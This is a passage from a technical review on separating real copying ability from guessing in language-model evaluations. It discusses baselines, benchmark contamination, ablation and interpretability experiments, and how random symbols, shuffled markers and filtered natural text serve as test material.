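For 26 letters, accuracies of 60% and 70% give values of *m* of 58.4% and 68.8%. The whole gain must then come from letters the model read from the input. However, *m* still includes every method that reads the input, both context matching and copying by position.

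### Where the formula fails

The formula treats copying and guessing as separate routes, but in language models they interact. In the cipher tests, GPT-4's language prior corrected some partly decoded words but introduced errors in others that the input alone would have determined. The formula can't represent such losses because *A* is never less than *m* in it.

The guess rate also depends on which items remain to be guessed. In a test of 100 letters, 50 might be easy to guess (90% success) and 50 hard (10%). A model that only guesses scores 50 on average. If it then learns to copy 40 of the easy letters, it must still guess 10 easy letters and 50 hard ones, so its expected score is 54. If it learns to copy 40 of the hard letters instead, its expected score is 86. The formula with a fixed *g* of 0.5 predicts 70 in both cases. Uniform random symbols avoid this problem because no symbol is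 easier to guess than another.

Chance can also produce a gain. If each model answers 100 independent items, the standard error of the difference between accuracies of 60% and 70% is about 6.7 points, so the improvement could easily be luck. With 1,000 items each, the standard error is about 2.1 points.

### How often researchers identify the source of a gain

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, object to papers that change many things at once without testing each separately, since only one of the changes may have produced the gain. Their main example is a series of published improvements in language modelling. A later study found that these came from better tuning of the training settings rather than from new network designs, and that well-tuned ordinary LSTMs did best.

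The usual approach is an ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time and measures the effect. Lipton and Steinhardt consider ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and also recommend robustness checks and close study of errors. An ablation can identify which change to a model raised *A*, but not whether it did so by raising *m* or *g*. A larger training set, for example, could raise either.

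*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in language-model benchmarks. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

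Bean and colleagues advise researchers to measure only the intended ability. If a task also requires a strict output format or knowledge of the world, researchers should test those skills separately. They also warn against reusing convenient material. For instance, a mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score does not predict performance on larger numbers.

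Scores combined across many benchmarks can still mix ability with other causes. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined two common ways of estimating a few underlying capabilities from many scores. In both, the main "capability" mostly tracked model size. Kearns proposes a third method, in which size helps predict capabilities, and capabilities predict scores with some measurement error. This method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the existing method based on scaling laws. However, all three methods infer capabilities from scores that rise and fall together, so a way of guessing that helped on many benchmarks could still look like a capability.

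### What baselines can show

The most direct way to estimate *g* is to build a guesser. For copying, this could be an n-gram model that predicts each letter from the correct letters before it, without access to the input. For tasks with several inputs, it could be a partial-input baseline, such as a hypothesis-only classifier for natural language inference. The guesser's accuracy is a lower bound on what guessing can achieve on the whole test, since a better guesser may exist. It does not measure how well the tested model guesses on the items that its algorithm fails to solve.

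A low baseline score can therefore be misleading. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrated this by adding a code word to every premise and hypothesis in SNLI, the inference dataset based on photo captions. Each pair of code words determined the label, but any single code word appeared with all three labels. A baseline that saw only the premise or only the hypothesis could not use the code, while a model that saw both could label every example from the code words alone.

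They also found a milder case in the original dataset. A BERT-based classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. The extra word let it solve 15% of the "hard" items, which are those the hypothesis-only version got wrong. For example, given the noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", it correctly chose contradiction. In similar training examples, a child was smiling at a camera. The full model scored 88.3%, so this shortcut accounts for at most a small part of its success, but a hypothesis-only test would have missed it.

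A baseline that sees only part of the input may succeed through a shortcut that the full model doesn't use. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this by editing the context of inference questions. Full models answered most of the edited items correctly, including ones designed to make partial-input models fail. The paper concludes that a successful baseline shows that full models might be ignoring important context, but doesn't prove that they are.

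Partial input can also reveal memorised test items. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each mathematics problem and let them continue. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest of the problem exactly and how often their continuation contained the right answer. MATH-500 is an older public benchmark, while the version of LiveMathBench used here was new.

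| Model | MATH-500, problem completed | MATH-500, answer right | LiveMathBench, problem completed | LiveMathBench, answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Mathematical skill cannot explain how Qwen recovered the exact wording of more than half the MATH-500 problems, and Qwen's failure on the newer benchmark suggests that the old problems were in its training data. The result does not show what Qwen does when it receives a complete problem, since a model that remembers a problem may also be able to solve it.

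### Crossing the models with the symbols

An experimenter can test the old and new models on natural text and on random symbols instead of estimating *g* with a separate guesser. The table continues the earlier example, with 26 random letters and the assumption that *m* is the same for both kinds of material.

| Model | English text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 23.1% |
| New, if it copies more | 70% | 42.3% |
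| New, if it guesses better | 70% | 23.1% |

The two explanations now predict different results. The difference between the two gains is called the interaction:

interaction = (new − old on English) − (new − old on random letters)

The difference is 10 − 19.2 = −9.2 points if the new model copies more, and 10 − 0 = +10 points if it guesses better.

Better copying raises the score on English less than the score on random letters, because half of the newly copied English letters would have been right anyway. An improvement in copying alone would therefore give a nonzero interaction. If both scores rose by ten points, the interaction would be zero, but the formula would give an increase in *m* from 0.20 to about 0.30 and in *g* from 0.50 to about 0.57, so the new model would have improved at both.

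The result depends on the assumption that *m* is the same for English and random letters. A pretrained model could copy more of the English even without guessing, because of its tokens and its language prior, and the calculation would then miscount some successful copying as guessing. The design is easier to interpret when both models receive the same kind of tokens in both conditions and differ in only one respect.

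An interaction can also change sign with the unit of measurement. Suppose one score rises from 90% to 95% and another from 50% to 60%. The second gain is larger in percentage points, but the first is larger in log-odds (0.75 against 0.41). An experimenter should therefore work out beforehand what each explanation predicts, as in the table, instead of relying on the interaction's sign.

Wu and colleagues used a related comparison to investigate why Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning with random rewards, rather than the usual rewards for correct answers. Earlier work had found this gain in Qwen2.5, but little or none in Llama 3.1. Either Qwen had memorised the benchmark and the training helped it retrieve the answers, or it was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped.

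To distinguish between the explanations, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations after Qwen's release, so Qwen could not have seen them. On these expressions, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that the earlier gains came from memory.

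The conclusion is plausible, especially alongside the test with incomplete problems, but this comparison alone does not establish it. The random problems were bare calculations with long decimal answers, while MATH-500 contains varied problems in words, so the two sets differ in more than whether they appeared in Qwen's training data. The researchers also found that Qwen's base model scored much lower when they put each question in the official chat format, and that much of its apparent gain came from adapting to that format, not from memory or mathematics. In such cases *m* or *g* in the formula would increase, although the model had only become better at presenting what it could already do.

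Knowing the lowest possible error makes it easier to divide a gain, much as knowing *g* does. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, studied a training method that replaces 15% of the input tokens with random ones. They used an artificial source in which each token depends only on the one before, so they could calculate its entropy *H*, the lowest average prediction error (loss) any model can reach on new data. They then split the loss at the end of training into four parts:

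*L*(final) = *H* + [*L*(abundant) − *H*] + [*L*(lowest) − *L*(abundant)] + [*L*(final) − *L*(lowest)]

*L*(abundant) is the loss of the same model trained on plentiful data, and *L*(lowest) is the lowest loss it reaches during training on limited data. The first bracket therefore measures the limits of the model and its training method, the second measures the loss added by having little data, and the third measures the rise in loss as the model keeps training on the same data. Shin and Kim call the third part memorisation. On two of the three sources for which they report the full split, random replacement reduced memorisation by about 60%, while changes in the other two parts cancelled out. On the most predictable source, replacement did not reduce memorisation and made the model worse.

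With random replacement, the part of the loss labelled "memorisation" fell, yet models reproduced more of their training passages word for word. The method had made memorising less harmful to predictions on new data without making the models memorise less. Even an exact breakdown of a gain may therefore not show what happened inside the model.

### Longer inputs and planted duplicates

Testing the old and new models on inputs longer than those used in training can show whether a gain depends on the training lengths. If the new model is better only at those lengths, it has probably not learned a general copying procedure. But exact-match accuracy can make this comparison misleading. If errors are independent and the new model gets 99% of symbols right instead of 98%, exact-match accuracy rises from 36% to 61% on strings of 50 symbols, but only from 0.004% to 0.7% on strings of 500. The gain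 seems to vanish on long strings even though the new model makes half as many errors at every length. Token accuracy at each length, or the position of the first error, would show the improvement.

A gain that persists on long random strings may still come from context matching, which the planted-duplicate test can detect. If the new model copies ordinary random strings better but fails when a run of five symbols occurs twice, it has probably become better at matching five symbols. If it still succeeds, it may be copying by position or matching a longer context. The experimenter can tell these apart by lengthening the repeated run, which should not affect copying by position.

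Total token accuracy is a poor measure for this test. If the model receives the correct earlier symbols at every step, context matching and copying by position normally disagree only about the symbol that follows each copy of the run. There are two such symbols in a string of 300, so getting both wrong would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researcher should score them separately.

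### Disabling the suspected component

Besides inferring a mechanism from a model's answers, as in the tests so far, researchers can disable the part of the network they think is responsible. In the example with *m* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.5, disabling the copying component alone should lower accuracy on English from 70% to 50%, and on random letters from 42% to 4%. In practice, other parts of the network may take over, or the intervention may damage something else.

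In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used such interventions to explain a temporary fall in accuracy. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". When choosing between the two names, Pythia models start near 50% accuracy, fall well below that early in training, and later become almost perfect. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy fell to 31.7% even as the model's predictions of ordinary text kept improving. Dahiya and Blondin attribute this fall to the model learning to copy the repeated name before it learned to suppress it.

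They first selected 21 of the model's 144 attention heads because their output favoured the wrong name. On separate prompts, they replaced each head's output with its average output on sentences in which no name was repeated. They used an average because the output from a single sentence might introduce a different name into the test. They then measured the model's internal score for the right name minus its score for the repeated name, which averaged −0.75 at the low point. Replacing the heads' outputs raised this difference by 0.80.

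Disabling many heads could change the answer for unrelated reasons, so the researchers compared the selected heads with 200 groups of similar ones. On a common set of prompts, the selected heads had an effect of 1.09, while none of the comparison groups exceeded 0.06. In a second model of the same size that they trained separately, the selected heads had an effect of 0.319, compared with 0.316 for the strongest comparison group, so the evidence that these particular heads mattered is much weaker for that model.

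Disabling the heads did not show that they copied names. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the information that the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, replacing it with information about another name. The model's score for the repeated name fell by 2.0, and its score for the substituted name rose by 2.3. This is stronger evidence for copying because the heads' effect depended on which name they read.

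A disabling experiment needs more than one measure because accuracy can stay high when the score difference falls sharply. In the fully trained model, disabling the head that later suppresses the repeated name reduced the score difference from 3.79 to 1.13, but accuracy was still 78%. In two larger models, accuracy was 90% and 99% after the researchers disabled the corresponding head. Someone who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the head hardly mattered in the largest model, although disabling it halved that model's score difference.

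Adding a component to a model can provide evidence that removing one cannot. Dahiya and Blondin copied the trained weights of the suppressing head into the early 160-million-parameter model, which raised its accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%. Copying the weights of eight other heads slightly worsened the score difference. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3%, so the head had learned to do something new, not just become stronger. But the transplant closed only 35% of the gap in score difference between the early and fully trained models, so other parts of the network also contributed to the recovery.

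Finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it for the behaviour in question. The early model's internal state contained a pattern that distinguished repeated names from new ones. Removing this pattern lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 23.0% at the strongest setting, whereas accuracy should have risen if the pattern had caused the wrong answers.

They also used an interaction to test a rival explanation, that the model notices that two names match and gives the matching name an extra boost. They measured the score *z* of a name when it appeared at both of two positions (*z*₁₁), at only one (*z*₁₀ or *z*₀₁), or at neither (*z*₀₀). An extra boost for matching names would make

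*I* = *z*₁₁ − *z*₁₀ − *z*₀₁ + *z*₀₀

positive. It was negative in all four models tested, and −1.05 in the main 160-million-parameter model. The second mention therefore added less than it would have on its own, which contradicts the rival explanation.

All these tests used English sentences. To find out whether a similar dip could occur without language, Dahiya and Blondin trained small transformers on sequences of three symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 50 or 100. In 90% to 98% of examples, the symbols were all different and the answer was the last one. In the rest, the third symbol repeated the first and the answer was the middle one:

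[*x*, *y*, *z*] → *z*, but [*a*, *b*, *a*] → *b*

In all ten training runs, accuracy on the rare examples fell below chance (1/*V*) at some point. In nine of them, replacing the repeated symbol at first made the model favour the right answer over that symbol, but later had the opposite effect. The data contained no English statistics that could have caused this.

A model that has learned only the common rule outputs *a* on every rare example and scores zero, so the dip is not very surprising. The researchers call the experiment a sufficiency result. It shows that a common copying rule with a rarer exception can produce such a dip. It does not show that the small transformers use the same mechanism as Pythia, or that such a rule and exception caused Pythia's accuracy to fall.

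Another of their experiments shows why a test should use new material even when the task has a clear rule. They trained transformers on ordinary text mixed with sentences from the naming task. When 5% of the training sequences came from the task, the final model scored 100% on names from those sequences and 90% on new names. At 30%, it still scored 100% on the familiar names but 76% on new ones, so a test with only familiar names would not have distinguished the two models.

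### What training adds

A researcher may correctly identify the mechanism behind a gain but be wrong about where the mechanism came from. In a transformer, the embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, the middle layers process these lists, and the unembedding layer turns the result into a prediction. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left the middle layers at their random starting values and trained only the embedding and unembedding layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new examples for networks that used 1,024 or 16 numbers per token.

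| Task | Frozen middle, 1,024 | Fully trained, 1,024 | Frozen middle, 16 | Fully trained, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Finding the value paired with a marker | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100.0 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

The wide networks solved all four tasks even though training never changed the layers that combine information from different positions. Zhong and Andreas argue that these random layers could already perform the necessary computations, and that training produced token encodings that used them. This usually required training both outer layers. When the researchers trained only the unembedding layer, accuracy on modular addition was 0.4%.

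Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because a smaller network with frozen middle layers learned only 5% of the arbitrary facts in a storage test, compared with 81% for a fully trained one. In the marker task, the network with frozen layers also developed attention patterns like those of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and read what came after it, as in context matching. Finding such a pattern is therefore not enough to show that training built it into the attention layers.

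The networks still learned the tasks, since the whole network, with its trained encoding, carries out a procedure that works on new examples. But the results are a reason for caution about claims that training created a capability, because it may only have made an existing one usable. For such claims, a network of the same size with frozen middle layers is a better baseline than chance.

Other baselines can measure how hard it would be to memorise the training data. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small transformer to add pairs of seven-digit binary numbers, using 12,288 of the 16,384 possible pairs. In fewer than 50 passes through the data, it learned to add the remaining pairs almost perfectly. They then kept the inputs and replaced the answers with random bits. After 1,000 passes, the model had memorised 87.8% of the training answers, and its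 accuracy on the remaining pairs had not improved.

The control makes it very unlikely that the model learned addition by memorising the pairs. Maltoni and Ferrara argue that the model converts the two numbers into internal values, combines these in a smooth calculation, and converts the result back into digits. If the intended algorithm is to add column by column and carry, as a person would, then even a perfect score and a successful control for memorisation do not show that the model uses it.

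The stage of training when a gain appears is another clue to its source. Belrose and colleagues found that networks learn simple statistics before more complex ones. Pythia models, for example, reached their best performance on text that matched only the single-token frequencies of natural text before they did so on text that matched its token-pair frequencies. If models learn a copying task in a similar order, *g* will tend to rise before *m*, and the earliest gains on natural text will be the most suspect.

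Belrose and colleagues also found evidence for this order by editing images. They changed the average pixel values and correlations in pictures of one class to match those of another, such as giving a picture of an aeroplane the statistics of birds. A network that recognised the object should have kept choosing the original class. Early in training, some networks chose the new class, out of ten, for more than 40% of the edited images. These networks became less sensitive to the statistics with further training.

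Neither experiment tested copying, and the order is only a tendency. Late gains can also come from statistics that a model picks up from the text it is reading. A researcher can check the source of a gain by testing copies of the model saved at different stages of training on both natural text and random symbols. If accuracy on natural text rises long before accuracy on random symbols rises above 1/*V*, the early gain probably came from guessing.

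## When is natural text the better test, and how can its statistics be controlled?

Uniform random symbols make it easier to explain why a score rose, but a model that copies them perfectly may still do badly on the text people want it to handle. Random strings differ from text in almost every statistic, and a pretrained model's tokenizer splits them into unusually small pieces. The skill being tested may also depend on regularities that random sampling removes.

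Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich estimated how much knowing one byte of Wikipedia text reduces the uncertainty about another. The reduction was about 2 bits for neighbouring bytes and still 0.1 to 0.5 bits for bytes 512 places apart. A model reading text can use these dependencies to select what to keep in memory or to recover from a misreading. It cannot do so in a test on random strings, because they lack these dependencies.

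The tokenizer problem is easier to avoid, because an experimenter can draw random tokens instead of random letters. The model then receives tokens of the usual size, although it has rarely seen them side by side.

### Skewed and bursty training data

Words in natural text cluster, so a rare name that appears once in an article will probably appear again soon. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether this clustering, which they call burstiness, affects what a transformer learns. They used pictures of handwritten characters instead of words. Each training sequence contained eight pictures, each followed by its label, and a ninth picture for the model to label.

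Every character kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore memorise the labels (in-weights learning), or look for the same character earlier in the sequence and repeat its label (in-context learning). In some sequences, the researchers drew all the characters uniformly at random from a set of 1,600. The ninth character then matched one of the first eight only about 0.5% of the time, so looking back hardly ever helped. In the bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times. Another character had also appeared three times, so the model could not succeed by repeating the most common label.

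The researchers measured in-context learning by showing the trained model new characters with arbitrary labels, and in-weights learning by showing it familiar characters that did not occur earlier in the sequence. A larger share of bursty sequences in training improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effects.

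In these experiments no model kept both abilities. That changed when the researchers made some characters much more common than others, using the rule

P(character of rank *x*) ∝ 1/*x*^α

When α was 0, all characters were equally common, and the model learned only in context. As α rose, it lost that ability and memorised the most common characters instead. Near α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, it did both well. With the 12,800 characters in this experiment, the ten most common make up about 29% of draws at α = 1, compared with 0.08% at α = 0. Chan and colleagues note that the best value may differ in other training setups. LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks never learned in context from the same kind of data.

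Random symbols may still be suitable for teaching a network to copy, despite these results. A copying task is extremely bursty, because every input symbol returns in the output, so the network benefits from looking back. But when symbol frequencies are uniform, the network gains little from storing information about particular symbols in its weights. The task therefore cannot show how a model balances information in its weights against information in its input, as it must with text. The experiments used images. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reproduces the effects in a minimal attention-only network, so they do not depend on a large model.

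### Does practice on random strings help with text?

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, trained a transformer with 60 million parameters on artificial tasks and then fine-tuned it on six practical ones. They expressed the benefit of each artificial task as a share of the benefit of ordinary pretraining on text:

share = (score after artificial task − score from random weights) / (score after text − score from random weights)

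The table shows two of the six practical tasks and the average share over all six. The summarisation score measures word overlap with a reference summary, and the reading score is the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Training before fine-tuning | Summarisation | Reading comprehension | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 18.9 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Copying random tokens | 30.2 | 26.1 | 46% |
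| Copying random tokens without repeats | 32.8 | 48.3 | 65% |
| Wikipedia, 10,000 steps | 34.0 | 67.1 | 77% |
| Web text, 524,000 steps | 35.8 | 77.5 | 100% |

Practice at copying closed 67% of the gap in summarisation, where much of the output repeats the input, but only 15% in reading comprehension. Even the 67% is not proof that the network transferred a copying skill, because part of the gain came from starting with weights of a suitable size. In another experiment, the researchers kept only the mean and spread of the weights in each part of a trained network and drew new random weights to match. This should destroy any learned procedure, yet it still gave 39% of the benefit of text on average.

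Artificial data with more structure can also help larger training runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), models trained on an artificial language of brackets before web text scored 2.4 points higher on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, than models trained on web text alone. A control gained 0.6 points.

### Do synthetic scores predict performance on text?

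Designers of new architectures often test them on associative recall. The network is given pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", then a key such as "B", and must output "3". Predicting text requires similar recall. If an article has mentioned Tim Rice, a model should predict "Rice" when "Tim" appears again. Gated-convolution networks, which process text with learned filters and need less computation than attention on long inputs, solved the usual version of the task perfectly.

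Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that gated-convolution networks were nevertheless worse than transformers at recall in real text. They trained 17 language models and compared their perplexity, which is prediction error expressed as a number of equally likely options. They then separated out the tokens that seemed to require recall, which were those completing a pair that had appeared earlier in the passage but was too rare in the training data for a model to know well. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the average gap between the gated-convolution networks and transformers.

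The table shows perplexity (lower is better) for models with about 360 million parameters. Hyena and RWKV are published designs, and BaseConv is a simplified one that the researchers built for analysis.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
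| BaseConv, attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| BaseConv, attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |

RWKV was slightly better than attention on the other tokens, so its whole deficit came from recall. The last two rows report a direct test of this explanation. Adding a little attention at random places made BaseConv worse, but adding it only where a token had occurred before removed most of the gap.

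The usual synthetic task did not reveal the problem because it tested recall of only one key, always at the end, from a vocabulary of typically fewer than 50 symbols. Arora and colleagues designed a version with many keys at varying positions and 8,192 symbols. Attention solved it with 64 numbers per token at every sequence length up to 512, while the gated-convolution networks needed at least as many numbers per token as there were tokens in the sequence. Both versions use arbitrary symbols, so randomness did not make the old one misleading. The researchers needed natural text to find the problem, but could then reproduce it with arbitrary symbols.

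Later studies disagree about how much synthetic tasks predict. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* uses a collection of small tasks called Mechanistic Architecture Design and cites evidence that the ranking of designs on these tasks predicts their ranking in large-scale language modelling. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025) uses the same collection and also mentions this correlation, but adds that language poses its own challenge. Both papers draw on the same 2024 work, so they are not independent confirmation. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) makes a narrower claim, based on research by Arora and colleagues, that design changes which improve associative recall also improve the copying of earlier sequences in natural language.

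*Physics of Language Models* (2025) defends synthetic tasks because they separate model designs clearly, with scores as far apart as 90% and 5%. It argues that web text contains few examples of multi-step reasoning and that simpler material obscures them. But the next part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), reports that most designs scored about the same on standard tests of knowledge and common sense once the experimenters had tuned every model and given them all matching budgets. Even a component that had done well on the synthetic tasks usually brought no clear gain. Either the synthetic differences matter little for text, or the standard tests are not sensitive enough to detect them. The 2026 paper also found that high scores on those tests did not guarantee basic skills at using the input, which gives some support to the second explanation.

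In *CogScale*, Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026) propose a more modest use, as a check before expensive training. They argue that scaling up a design that cannot solve basic memory tasks is futile. But in the 2015 copying experiments, plain LSTMs almost never copied long random strings, though they handled equally long sentences from small artificial grammars. A failure on random symbols may therefore rule out a design that would have worked on more structured material.

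### Random identifiers as keys

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested the same models on a random task and a natural one. In the random task, the model received up to 300 key-value pairs of random 128-bit identifiers and had to return the value for a given key. The researchers avoided words because features of language might confound the result. A model has practically no chance of guessing an identifier, though one that copied a value at random from a list of 300 would be right 0.3% of the time. In the natural task, the model answered a question using 10 to 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of these questions correctly without any passages, which means that much of its score did not depend on reading them.

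On both tasks, several models did worst when the relevant item was in the middle of the input, but the same remedy did not work for both. When the researchers put the key before the list as well as after it, the long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 100% on 300 pairs, up from 45.6% at the worst position. Repeating the question in the same way barely changed the results on the Wikipedia passages. Looking up a key requires only an exact match, after which the model can repeat what follows, whereas a question rarely repeats the exact words of the passage that answers it.

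These models are now old, but a larger comparison a year later also found a weak link. In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 59 models on long inputs and concluded that simple synthetic tests do not reliably predict performance in applications. One reason is that most models scored perfectly on the popular "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a short fact in a long text, so the test could not rank those models. Yen and colleagues still included harder lookup tasks, some with random identifiers, because scores on them correlated well with scores on practical tasks. The correlation makes these tasks useful, but because they were selected for it, it is not evidence that synthetic tasks generally predict practical performance.

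### Names replaced by shuffled markers

An experimenter can also keep natural text and randomise only the part that gives the answer away. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues did this with news articles in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015). They collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, both of which summarise each story in bullet points. Removing a name or other entity from a bullet point turns it into a question about the article, and this produced more than a million questions.

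Some of the questions could be answered without reading the article. For example, an n-gram model trained on the Daily Mail would easily fill in "cancer" in "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X", because the newspaper so often writes about beating cancer. The same guess would work for a headline asking whether fish oils can help fight prostate X.

To prevent this, a program finds all the expressions in an article that refer to the same entity and replaces them with a marker. The television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, for instance, becomes "ent212" in both the article and the question, and the producer he allegedly struck becomes "ent193". The program then shuffles the markers every time it loads the example, because a model could otherwise learn facts about ent212 just as it learns facts about Clarkson. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes a shuffled marker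 as only a pointer, with no meaning of its own.

The markers leave the statistics within each article intact, although Hermann and colleagues wrote that performance on their data "truly measures reading comprehension capability". An article mentions about 26 entities on average, so a random choice among them would be right about 4% of the time. On the CNN test questions, always choosing the most frequently mentioned entity was right 33.2% of the time, or 39.3% after excluding entities that appear in the question, compared with 63.8% for the best network.

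A year later, in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) reached 67.9% on the same questions with a classifier that used a short list of simple, hand-designed features. The most important feature was whether the one or two words beside the blank also appeared beside a candidate in the article. Removing it lowered accuracy on the development questions from 67.1% to 60.5%. Shuffled markers prevent a model from using n-grams it learned from other articles, but the model can still match n-grams between the question and the article.

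They also built a neural network, which scored 72.7%, and examined 100 of the CNN questions by hand.

| How the article supports the answer | Questions | Correct answers by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same words around the blank | 13 | 13 |
| A paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Partial clues | 19 | 17 |
| Several sentences needed | 2 | 1 |
| Errors in matching names to entities | 8 | 3 |
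| Ambiguous or too hard for people | 17 | 1 |

Hermann and colleagues said that most questions required several sentences, but Chen and colleagues found only two in their sample of 100 that did. They put 25 in the last two groups and concluded that accuracy could not rise much above 75%. The sample is small, but the network's near-perfect accuracy on paraphrases and exact matches supports their view that it had almost reached the limit.

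Some of the errors came from the replacement itself. In one example, the program gave different markers to "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge", who are the same person. The network's answer was marked wrong because it used one marker and the answer key used the other. Removing names also makes some questions impossible for a human reader. But the program has already identified which expressions refer to the same entity, which makes the task easier than ordinary reading. The markers may also be less effective with a current language model, which could have been trained on the original article and recognise the story from its other details.

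Yen and colleagues use related controls. In some tests they replace the names in novels, and in others they replace meaningful category labels, such as "location", with numbers, so that a model has to learn the categories from the examples in its input.

### Invented and shuffled words

Invented words go further than markers because they can remove all familiar vocabulary while keeping the layout of a text. In one task that Wu and colleagues tested, the model has to summarise documents made of nonsense sentences, such as "dkb spf hpd vfb nwg", by operations such as copying a sentence that contains a keyword. The designer still knows the correct procedure, and knowledge of the world can't help the model. But a pretrained model may react to the strangeness of the words, as QwQ-32B did when it kept rechecking nonsense it had decoded correctly. A milder option is to keep a familiar format and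 randomise only its contents. The recall test in *Olmo Hybrid*, for example, presents random bits in a form that resembles program code.

Shuffling the words of a passage has almost the opposite effect. It keeps every word, with its spelling and frequency, and changes only the order, so a guesser can still use word frequencies and complete a half-written word. Shuffling also affects more than the guess rate, as the copying tests on shuffled web text showed.

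The kind of shuffle also matters, because a model can learn the rule behind a fixed rearrangement, but a fresh random one has no rule to learn. *Anything Goes?* (2025) repeats an earlier experiment that trained language models on several kinds of shuffled English. It used a tenth of the original data, and the kinds ranked in exactly the same order of difficulty. Anyone who reports a result for "shuffled text" should therefore say which shuffle they used.

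### Dropping the items that a baseline solves

Filtering can control the statistics of natural text without changing the text itself. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) describes passages chosen so that a reader can guess the last word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. The researchers took passages from unpublished novels and discarded any in which at least one of four simple language models gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more. They kept a remaining passage only if two people in turn guessed the word from the whole passage, and then none of up to ten others guessed it in three tries from the last sentence. About one in 25 of the passages that people saw remained.

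The filter worked as intended against simple models. An LSTM guessed 21.9% of the last words in unfiltered passages from the same novels and none in LAMBADA, and an n-gram model fell from 19.1% to 0.1%. These drops are weak evidence about the models' ability to use a wider context, because the filter had removed the passages that were easy for similar models. Paperno and colleagues say that standard language models are "bound to fail" on the dataset by design. The human guesses make the test informative because they show that the remaining passages have answers a reader can find.

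Filtering also changed the mix of words. The missing word appears earlier in the passage in more than 80% of LAMBADA items, compared with less than 15% of the unfiltered passages. Names make up 48% of the answers and verbs only 7.7%, because people can often guess a verb from its own sentence. This created a small shortcut. Choosing a random capitalised word from the passage is right 7.3% of the time in LAMBADA and practically never in unfiltered passages. A high score is therefore mostly evidence of skill at recalling a word already used in the passage, and weaker evidence of skill at predicting events.

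### Choosing the symbols

The best material depends on what the designer wants to know. The last column of the table gives the main weakness that remains.

| Designer's question | Choice of symbols | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model read and reproduce every symbol? | Fresh, uniform random symbols | Context matching can give a perfect score |
| Does it keep track of position? | Random strings with planted duplicates, plus repetitive strings | Repetitive strings are easier to guess |
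| Does it favour likely text over the input? | The same rule with likely and unlikely answers | Length and tokens must match |
| Can it find an exact item in a long input? | Random identifiers as keys and values | The result may not carry over to questions about text |
| Does it answer from the article or from background knowledge? | Natural text with shuffled name markers | Replacement errors, and frequent names within the article |
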